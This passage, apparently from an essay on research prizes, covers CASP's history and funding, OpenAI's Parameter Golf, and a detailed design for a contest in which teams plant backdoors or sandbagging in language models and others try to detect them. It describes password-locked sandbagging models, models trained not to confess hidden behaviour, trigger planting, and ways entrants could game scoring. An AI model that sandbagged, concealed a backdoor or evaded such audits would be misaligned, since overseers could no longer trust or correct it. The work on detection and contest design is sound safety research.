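where A₁ and A₂ are the accuracy on the contest problem before and after the contest begins, and B₁ and B₂ are the accuracy on the other problem at the same times. Suppose accuracy rises from 40 to 60 on the first problem and from 42 to 54 on the second. The contest gets credit for 8 of the 20 points, and the other 12 go to better chips, more data and whatever else helped both.

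The comparison is fair only if the two problems would have improved at the same rate without a contest, and organisers do not choose problems at random. CASP (2026) made complexes of antibodies and other immune proteins a separate category after two promising approaches had appeared in earlier rounds. If accuracy now improves faster there than elsewhere, the new category may have caused it, or the organisers may have correctly predicted it. A method invented for one problem may also help with the other, which would make the contest's effect look smaller than it is.

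Timing matters for safety contests too. If the driving races and ImageNet get too much credit because the technology was ready, the trojan and alignment contests may get too much blame for results limited by immature technology. Without AlphaFold, even a perfectly organised CASP would have looked like a disappointment for more than two decades.

### Who keeps a contest going

CASP was still running when the technology was ready. Two of its founders, Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis, remain on the organising committee after 32 years. *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024* describes a centre at the University of California, Davis, which handles all the data, as the contest's "operational engine". By 2006, contestants were voting on major rule changes at each conference.

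The assessors are not allowed to compete in the area they judge. They also introduce new ways to measure predictions. In 2006, for example, Randy Read tested whether a predicted shape was good enough to help solve a protein's structure from X-ray measurements. AlphaFold2's prediction later helped Lupas and colleagues in this way.

CASP also depends on laboratories for unpublished structures, and they have supplied about 1,300 over sixteen rounds. In 2006 nearly all came from large public programmes that measured structures in bulk, but the main US programme had ended by the 2016 round. In 2024 the organisers had to collect 101 targets from 56 groups in 15 countries. CASP offers these groups co-authorship of papers in a special journal issue. Suitable targets have become harder to find as prediction has improved, because the organisers now mostly want structures that AlphaFold3 gets wrong.

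For most of CASP's history, little happened between one conference and the next prediction season. *Engaging the Community* (Elofsson, Kretsch and colleagues, 2025) puts this gap at a year and a half. In 2023 the organisers set up special interest groups, which hold online seminars to keep people talking.

CASP's weak point is its funding. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) supported it from 1994 to 2025. A copy of the NIH grant record, *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, shows an award of $638,990 for 2024 and an end date of 31 May 2025. *AI for scientific discovery is a social problem* cites CASP's recent funding troubles as a sign of how fragile such institutions are. The 2026 round still took place, with a conference in Rome at the end of November. CASP's website still names the NIH's institute for general medical sciences as its sponsor, but it isn't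 clear whether the institute renewed the grant or who paid for the round.

The grant was small. If the other year of a two-year round cost the same as 2024, it came to about $1.3 million per round, or roughly $12,700 for each of the 101 targets, not counting what the laboratories spent to measure the structures. By comparison, DARPA spent $7.8 million to run a single desert race.

Some capability contests have also stopped running, including D3R, which for some years tested predictions of how drug molecules bind to proteins. But other groups copied CASP's design, and some of those contests are still running. Bigler-Coyne lists CAPRI, on how proteins interact, and CAFA, on what proteins do.

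Few safety contests have had similar support. The AI Alignment Prize ended after 14 months, partly because two volunteers found it too much work, and CodaLab lists only two editions of the Trojan Detection Challenge. TrojAI had government funding and a permanent testing laboratory, but it was a research programme with a planned end, and there was no independent community to take over its leaderboard. None of these efforts lasted long enough to go through a flat period like the one CASP survived.

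### Parameter Golf

In March 2026 OpenAI opened Parameter Golf, a capability challenge that it openly used to look for talent. Entrants built the best small language model they could. The model and its training code together had to fit into 16 megabytes, and training could take no more than ten minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips.

The score measured how well the model predicted text it had not seen:

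bits per byte = −(1/B) Σ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, and B is the length of the text in bytes. Lower is better. OpenAI's example model scored 1.2244, which means that it could in principle compress 1,000 bytes of text to about 153. The best entry in a side track for experimental ideas scored 1.12, or about 140 bytes.

OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 participants in eight weeks, although OpenAI's official terms set a period of about six. The cloud company Runpod sponsored $1 million of computing, so entrants did not need the backing of a laboratory. According to Runpod's *OpenAI Parameter Golf*, the best participants could be invited to job interviews, with a group of new hires planned for June.

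OpenAI calls the contest a "meaningful talent discovery surface" and says such challenges can reveal taste and persistence in machine learning. It does not say how many people it interviewed or hired. Some entrants valued the opportunity itself. tims-ml, a self-taught entrant with no computer science degree, writes that open competitions are among the few places that judge people by what they can do rather than by their résumé.

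But it was hard to tell whose ability a score measured. The vast majority of entrants said they had used AI coding agents. The agents made it much easier to try out an idea, and many entries were small changes to the leading entry at the time. One entry that OpenAI praised combined two or three earlier ones and added new improvements. An employer reading the leaderboard would have to work out how much the entrant, the agent and earlier entrants each contributed to a good score. OpenAI lists attribution among the problems that agents created.

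Agents also spread mistakes, sometimes copying other people's entries that had broken the rules and scored unusually well, then developing the same invalid ideas further. On some days hundreds of submissions arrived, more than the staff could read, so OpenAI built a program on its coding agent, Codex, to flag doubtful entries for people to review. Some participants also made checking tools, which appeared to help beginners stay within the rules. One entrant and their agent published a running bulletin that explained the leading methods to everyone else.

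The scores were easy to compute. Retraining all 2,000 entries for ten minutes each on eight chips would take about 2,700 chip-hours, a small amount for a company like OpenAI, and its staff independently reproduced every entry on the main leaderboard. Deciding whether a clever entry had improved the model or exploited the way OpenAI tested it was harder and required human judgement. Some entries, for example, kept training the model during the test, using text that had already been scored. OpenAI allowed this, but only after careful review.

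## How to design a safety challenge

Many disappointments in safety contests result from choices the organisers made before the first entry arrived. The organisers of the 2017 image contest averaged scores across attackers, although the goal was to withstand the worst one. In the 2023 trojan contest, the organisers gave half the marks for producing the harmful outputs, even with strings nobody had planted. Organisers can avoid most such mistakes by making their decisions in order, because each decision limits the later ones.

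### Ten decisions

1. Write down the real-world claim that a win would support. "This program finds hidden behaviour in models from strangers and rarely accuses a sound one" would do, because a company could act on it. Rethink Priorities, in a quick study of very large alignment prizes written in 2022, adds that entrants need to know what a winning entry must achieve. It isn't enough to tell them that five researchers will have to like it.

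2. Choose a task with a score, and list what the task leaves out. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether people can spot sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. Their stand-ins were models that they had trained to do badly unless a password was present. A model that decided for itself to underperform might write out its plan, but these models never do, so nobody can catch them by reading their reasoning.

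3. Fix what each side may do. In the sandbagging study, the hiding team could train its models in almost any way, but not against detectors that read a model's internal activity. The detecting team could not compare the submitted models with one another or look for the originals. These bans ruled out the shortcut that won the SaTML language contest, where entrants compared five copies of one model.

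4. Plant the faults, and check them from both sides. Taylor and colleagues required a sandbagging model to score at least 10 percentage points better with its password on at least one test. A clean model had to stay within five points of the model it came from. Organisers should also check how widely a trigger works. Jane Street wanted its practice model to react to the first 15 digits of pi, but *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that it often reacted to any mention of pi. saladino93, in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, describes doubting a nearly correct answer because so many prompts worked.

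5. Keep the test secret, and prove that it hasn't changed. The people who build the test can give it away too. Kruger searched the public profiles of Jane Street's organisers and found traces of a deleted code repository that he believed they had used to plant the trojans. Vulcora's *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* describes a small contest of July 2026 whose organisers published a cryptographic commitment in advance. This is a string computed from the answer. Nobody can work backwards from it, but once the organisers reveal the answer, anyone can repeat the computation and confirm that they didn't switch it.

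6. Pay an opposing side to attack the entries after the deadline. In the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge the side that moved last won, so a score from before the attack means little. Entrants should hand in their work and make no more changes. The attackers then get the code and several weeks, and the score is whatever survives.

7. Subtract what a more capable model would achieve anyway. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, gave an AI agent various tools for finding hidden behaviour in 56 altered models. Using ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts, and with the best tool in 58.0%. The tool deserves credit for the difference of 22.5 points. Organisers have to repeat the plain run whenever a better general-purpose model comes out. They should also record what each team spends. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the top two teams spent the most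 on language models, about twice as much as the third, according to Trail of Bits.

8. Renew the test each round, with new people planting faults in new ways. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On models that had learned it from examples, and had then had the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing, the rate was 22.2%. A contest with only the easier kind could crown a tool that fails on the harder one. Keeping a small secret part of the test unchanged lets organisers tell a better detector from an easier test.

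9. Set the purse, and cover the costs that would keep good entrants out. saladino93 spent a few hundred euros on rented computers at the end of the Jane Street contest, partly because the free access had failed for one model. ARC Prize awarded milestone prizes partway through its 2026 contest and described how the winning entries worked, as Faisal reports, so rivals could learn from them before the end. The size of the prize shouldn't reward delay. Vulcora doubled its bounty daily, up to $51,200. An entrant who already had the answer would gain by waiting another day unless a rival was more likely than not to claim the money first.

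10. Require winners to publish, with a narrow exception. A recipe for a trojan that no finalist can find would help attackers more than defenders. Someone independent of the sponsor should decide what to hold back and for how long, under rules written before the contest, because a sponsor may be tempted to call an embarrassing result dangerous.

### A contest between hiders and detectors

The sandbagging study is the closest precedent for a contest on hidden behaviour. A hiding team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. The team gave some models harmless oddities, such as double negatives or sudden switches between Greek, Chinese and Arabic, to make models that did not sandbag look suspicious. One of these was a small model padded with layers that did nothing, so it looked weak for its size.

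The detecting team had 160 person-hours. It wrongly suspected all three clean models and judged only one model, Cedar, fit to use. Cedar was sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, the team classified two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues point out that ten models, counting five from a practice game, are too few for any statistical guarantee.

A larger contest could have 12 hiding teams, each of which builds 25 clean models and five altered ones, for a total of 300 clean and 60 altered models. Only a referee knows which are which. Detecting teams submit programs, the organisers run them on all 360 models, and each program flags or passes each model.

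Only programs could check 360 models. The detecting team in the sandbagging study had 32 person-hours per model in its first attempt. At that rate, 360 models would take 11,520 hours, or almost six years of one person's work. Every clean model also needs some harmless extra training. Otherwise a program could get a perfect score just by detecting which models had extra training.

### How many clean models

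Suppose the claim includes a false-alarm rate below 1%. By the same reasoning as for failed attacks on a defence, being 95% confident of this takes enough clean models, n, that a detector with a rate of exactly 1% would get through without a false alarm at most 5% of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.07

The smallest whole number is 299. (The rule of three gives 300.) A single false alarm raises the requirement to 473 models.

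This test is hard on good detectors. The table shows how often a detector would get through all 299 models without a false alarm.

| True false-alarm rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.01% | 97% |

A detector twice as good as the claim requires would fail to achieve a perfect record more than three times out of four, so organisers shouldn't make all the prize money depend on one. They could award a certificate for a perfect record and pay out the money under a different rule.

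Having several finalists also makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. If ten detectors all had a true rate of 1% and made their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one would earn the certificate would be about 40%. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 525 clean models.

The calculation also assumes that the clean models are independent samples of the models the claim is about. If each hiding team makes 25 near-copies of one model, a detector will tend to flag all of them or none, so the organisers in effect have only 12 samples, one per team. Twelve samples without a false alarm show only that the false-alarm rate is below about 22%. Hiding teams therefore need to start from different models and vary their training, which costs more than changing a random seed.

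Organisers can use the 60 altered models to estimate a detector's miss rate. If the detector misses none, they can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 5%. If it catches half, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, which is precise enough to tell a good detector from a poor one but not to rank two similar ones.

### What the models would cost

The 20,000 GPU-hours that *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports for Jane Street's three large models work out at about 6,667 per model, or 2.4 million for 360 models. (A GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for an hour.)

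Estimating the cost in dollars requires assuming that the 20,000 hours cover everything needed to produce three working models, that the chips were Nvidia H100s, and that a clean model with decoy training costs as much as an altered one. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026, completed H100 rentals cost $2.74 an hour by one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At those prices, the models would cost between $6.6 million and $8.5 million.

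GPU rental prices can change a lot while organisers are still planning. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that one-year contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. That increase would have added about $1.6 million to the cost of this contest. Organisers also need to find enough chips, since building all the models within three months would keep about 1,100 running day and night.

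*AuditBench* suggests a much cheaper way. For half of its larger models, Sheshadri and colleagues trained an existing model with 70 billion weights on 6,000 conversations. If a conversation averages 2,000 word fragments, that makes 12 million fragments. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each fragment:

6 × 70 billion × 12 million ≈ 5 × 10¹⁸ operations

An H100 running at 400 trillion operations per second takes about 3.5 hours to do this. Doubling that time to allow for a second stage, in which the model learns not to confess, gives 7 GPU-hours per model.

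| How the organisers build 360 models | GPU-hours | Cost at $2.74 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| All large, at Jane Street's rate | 2.4 million | $6.6 million |
| All with 70 billion weights and light training | 2,520 | $7,000 |
| 30 large, 330 light | 202,310 | $554,000 |

Even if the second figure were ten times too low, the corrected amount would still be small. The figure leaves out failed attempts, the cost of writing the conversations and everybody's wages, which would then be the main expenses.

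Model size accounts for surprisingly little of the saving. DeepSeek-V3, the model that Jane Street altered, has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for each word fragment, so it needs less arithmetic per fragment than a 70-billion-weight model that uses all of its weights. Most of the saving must come from lighter training, from avoiding the overhead of running very large models, and perhaps from failed attempts included in Jane Street's total.

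The cheap models would make the results less convincing. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that light training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, so their models may be easier to audit than one whose bad behaviour developed gradually. Methods that work on small models may also be unaffordable on large ones. saladino93 found the secret of Jane Street's practice model by exaggerating the differences between its weights and those of the original until it began to output the golden ratio, but doing the same with the large models would have cost too much.

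The mixed option in the last row is probably the best value. It includes enough lightly trained models for the statistics, and the 30 large ones show whether the detectors rank in the same order on large models. If they don't, the organisers should limit their claim to lightly trained models. Either way, 30 is too few to certify a 1% false-alarm rate for large models.

### A payout rule

AIC FEE CTU's *CTU's team AlquistCoder places second in Amazon Nova AI Challenge finals* reports that second place among the defenders was worth $100,000. Prizes by rank are simple, but a team in second place then has no reason to care how many false alarms it raises as long as third place stays behind. In a contest between hiders and detectors, the organisers could pay by the point instead. A detector's score is

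points = H − 9F

where H is the number of altered models it catches and F the number of clean ones it flags. If a team thinks a model has a probability q of being altered, flagging it gains q points on average and loses 9(1 − q). Flagging pays only if q is above 90%. The referee in the sandbagging study set the same level of confidence for a successful detection.

The scoring is reversed for hiding teams, which earn one point each time a detector misses one of their altered models and nine each time a detector flags one of their clean models.

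The ten best detectors from a qualifying round on other models enter the final. The organisers also run a standard AI agent without special tools on the final's models. If it scores 20, detecting teams receive $2,500 for every point above 20, and hiding teams receive $2,500 for every point. The calculation for both sides excludes any detector that does not beat the standard agent.

For example, a detector that catches 38 altered models and raises one false alarm scores 29 points. Its team receives $22,500 for the nine points above 20. The hiding teams share 31 points, for the 22 models the detector missed and the false alarm, and receive $77,500. The two amounts add up to $100,000 for any detector that beats the standard agent, because every point one side loses goes to the other. With ten finalists, the sponsor pays at most $1 million.

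A detecting team that flagged every model would catch all 60 altered ones but raise 300 false alarms, finishing with −2,640 points and earning nothing. Excluding such a detector also protects the sponsor, because the hiding teams would otherwise collect 2,700 points, or $6.75 million, from that one entry. A team that flags nothing scores zero and earns nothing, provided the organisers never set the bar below zero, even if the standard agent's score is negative.

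A hiding team might sell its answers to a detecting team. If the detecting team then catches three more of the hiding team's models, it gains $7,500 and the hiding team loses $7,500, so their combined winnings don't change. But a win may also bring customers or a job offer, which the rule doesn't offset. Organisers can recalculate each detecting team's score 12 times, leaving out a different hiding team each time, and investigate any that does suspiciously well on one team's models.

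The most tempting trick is to submit bad models. An altered model that hardly ever misbehaves would escape all ten detectors and earn its makers $25,000. To prevent this, the referee could run each altered model 100 times with its trigger and 100 times without, and reject it unless the behaviour appears in at least 30 of the runs with the trigger and almost none of the runs without. Makers could earn even more by submitting a "clean" model with a real fault they did not declare, which would bring them $225,000 if all ten detectors flagged it.

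Detecting teams therefore need a right of appeal. If a team can show that a model it flagged does misbehave, the referee cancels all flags on that model, and its makers lose their winnings. But a team might fail to prove a subtle fault, and some faults are unintended. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, did not remove the oddities that their models had from the start. The organisers would be safer training the clean models themselves, following each hiding team's recipe without the harmful part. With 300 clean models, losing more than one makes the certificate impossible, so the organisers should also train spares.

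The prize money would not cover the cost of large models. If the average finalist scored 35 points, the average hiding team would win about $52,000, but 30 models at Jane Street's rate would cost that team $548,000. No team that cared about money would enter on those terms, so the sponsor would have to pay for the computing.

### What people are proposing now

Delaney expects the most from prizes for hardware that verifies how people use computing power. A sponsor could pay for a working prototype that meets limits on cost and quality, or for zero-knowledge proofs, instead of promising to buy finished devices. These proofs would let a data centre prove some fact about its work without revealing the rest.

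It is easy to test whether such a device works when everyone cooperates, but much harder to show that a data centre's owner can't get around it. This is a negative goal, like robustness. The contest would need paid attackers with tools, months of time and their own copies of the device. A winning prototype would be of little use until governments or companies agreed to install it.

Scored tasks in interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, are cheaper to organise. So are tasks in AI control, which aims to prevent harm even from a misaligned model. For control, Delaney suggests that entrants build a supervisor from a weak model. Within a compute limit, the supervisor would have to catch a stated share of the malicious actions of a stronger model that has been deliberately misaligned. This task fits most of the ten decisions well, though the usual doubt about planted faults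 applies.

He worries that a prize for a particular method could be out of date within a year, citing sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can name. *AuditBench* supports his concern. Sparse autoencoders gave the agent little benefit overall, although they helped with some behaviours. A tool that steered models towards honesty reduced the agent's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%, partly because models reported faults they didn't have. Organisers can reduce this risk by scoring entries on whether they find the fault and letting entrants choose the method.

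A reader of Delaney's essay proposed a "Nobel prize for AI safety", with a trusted panel choosing the year's best work in research, policy and building the field. The reward would be mainly prestige, although another reader pointed out that money can help a new award gain prestige. Delaney suggests limiting such awards to people outside the leading AI companies, because they would care more about the money. He doubts that judging is the best use of experts' time.

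A yearly panel may also judge work too early to tell whether it matters. Another reader proposes having ten successive juries judge each year's work, the first after one year and the last after ten. Each jury would have $10 million to award for each year it considered, so ten years of work would receive 100 awards totaling $1 billion. Later juries would know which ideas had lasted, but a researcher who needs an income can't wait ten years for a verdict. The reader thinks everything would depend on choosing the juries.

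The boldest proposal is a prize of $1 billion or more for solving alignment. Rethink Priorities estimated what such a prize might buy, in a study that took about 16 hours and that its writer calls very preliminary. The estimate starts from a guess that people have spent 7 million hours on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous math problems. If an alignment prize attracted a fortieth as much work, or 175,000 hours, it would cost about $5,700 per hour of research for a $1 billion prize and about $570 for a $100 million prize.

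By comparison, a researcher who earns $300,000 a year costs roughly $150 an hour. The study mentions that very large salaries might be a better use of the money, since they buy full-time work. The comparison makes the prize look slightly worse than it is, because a sponsor pays nothing if nobody wins, and a real solution would be worth far more than $1 billion. But the sponsor would still have to set the money aside for years, and Rethink Priorities warns that an unclaimed or badly defined prize could damage the whole field's reputation.

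The main obstacle is the lack of a suitable question. The study recommends waiting for one that nearly all alignment researchers accept, that appeals to the people meant to work on it, and that has survived criticism from someone who doubts the whole idea. It leans towards several smaller problems with smaller prizes. If researchers found a question precise enough for a computer to check the answer, the hours people spent on it might hardly matter. AI systems have already proved famous conjectures, so the company with the strongest model might collect the prize.

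### When to use something else

A contest is a poor choice when nobody can say what would count as winning. Delaney sees this problem in AI policy, and it applies to much of alignment theory too. Grants suit such work better because a grant-maker can support a promising line of thought without describing its result in advance. Grants also make more sense when the likely winner is obvious, since a sponsor can pay that team directly. The same is true when researchers need to share unfinished results and failed attempts, which competitors have reasons to hide.

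Some questions require access that a company won't give to strangers. Studying how a new model's behaviour changes during training, for example, requires the intermediate versions and the training records, which the company's staff have and a few outside researchers could get under contract. Work that would be dangerous to publish, such as measuring how much a model helps with making a biological weapon, is also better left to these groups, because a public contest draws attention to the subject and the winning entry may need to stay secret.

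Drawing on the Center for AI Safety's prizes, Rethink Priorities reports that people are much more likely to enter if the topic is already part of mainstream research. It suggests waiting to launch a prize until a well-cited paper has set out the problem. Before then, the money may do more good paying somebody to write that paper.

A small study by paid staff can also answer a first question much more cheaply than a contest. With only a handful of people and a few models, Taylor and colleagues found that retraining a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance on that test. The same retraining sometimes improved clean models too, so it removes sandbagging more reliably than it detects it. The 299 clean models are useful for measuring how often the method would wrongly flag a clean model, but they were worth paying for only once there was a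 method to test.
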